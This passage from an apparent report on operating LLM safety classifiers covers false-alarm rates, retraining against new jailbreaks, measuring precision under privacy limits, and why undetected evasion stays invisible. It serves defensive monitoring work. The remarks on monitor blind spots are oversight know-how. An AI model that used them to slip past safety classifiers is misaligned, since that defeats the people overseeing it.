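The false-alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of ordinary chat, code, creative writing and other harmless prompts. Even if only 5.6% of 500-request batches set off a false alarm, a service would get about 110 false alarms per million requests. A team should therefore set the alarm threshold using its own traffic from shadow mode. When the alarm goes off, the team should read a new sample of requests before concluding that the classifier has become less accurate.

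### Updating a classifier in production

Customers and red-teamers can find new attacks that an alarm misses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, updates a classifier that already screens its customers' traffic. The company learns of new jailbreaks from customers, its own red-team exercises, research papers and security forums. To find new kinds of harmful content, it also runs software that picks out conversations unlike the training data and groups similar ones. Staff examine a group once it has 30 conversations.

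When staff confirm a new threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, and Sangfor retrains the classifier. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. From April to June 2026, the automated process handled 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the other, an attack in a language for which the models generated poor training data.

Live traffic showed that the classifier missed harmful requests and flagged harmless ones. On a test set drawn mainly from that traffic, the version launched on March 30 caught only 42.6% of requests for help with gambling. After the gambling update, the classifier caught 98.9% of those requests and flagged 1.5% of the harmless items in the same set. On another test set, the March 30 version caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones.

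Sangfor counts a threat as handled if the new version of the classifier reaches an F1 score of at least 95% on it and loses no more than five points on earlier threats. Handling 14 of 15 threats by this standard does not mean that the classifier catches 14 of every 15 attacks. The 15 include only threats that somebody discovered, so the count has the same verification bias as a team's count of known attacks. Several of the paper's authors worked at Sangfor, and nobody outside the company has checked the results on its live traffic.

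Frequent updates also make production measurements go out of date faster. A precision estimate for the March version may be wrong for the June version, so the team has to review new flags after each update. If it releases a version every two weeks, it may never collect enough confirmed attacks to estimate any single version's recall.

### What stays unsettled after launch

In some services, customers' contracts or privacy rules forbid anyone to read the requests. The team can then count flags but cannot label them, so it cannot measure their precision. To address this, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, trained a separate model on labelled public data to estimate whether each of a classifier's decisions is correct. They used 13 datasets and three open classifiers, and tested the model on datasets it had not seen.

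The estimates were useful for ranking decisions. Overall, the classifiers were wrong about 33% to 44% of the time. Faulkner and colleagues could hold the error rate to 15% by keeping only the decisions that the best models rated most likely to be correct, which were 37.5% to 52.0% of the total. But the estimated probabilities differed from the observed accuracy by about 20 percentage points or more on average, so a team could not use them to calculate accuracy in production. The method was much less useful when the model had only noisy fingerprints of the requests, as the strictest privacy rules may require. With the error rate held to 10%, it kept 14.4% of one classifier's decisions and less than 2% of the other two classifiers' decisions.

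Some harms are so rare that real traffic reveals little about whether a classifier catches them, even when people can read everything. A chemical-weapons classifier may run for a year without a capable attacker trying to get past it. The team could learn from its flags how much it interferes with ordinary chemistry, but would still depend on hired attackers to learn what it misses. A sample of separate requests is also unlikely to reveal an attack that spans many agents, as the one on Hugging Face did.

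Running the classifier for longer will not, by itself, show whether attackers have found a way around it. A successful attack produces no flag, and the person who found it has little reason to tell the company. A bug bounty gives some people a reason, but if no reports arrive, the company still cannot tell whether attackers failed, kept their method to themselves or never tried.
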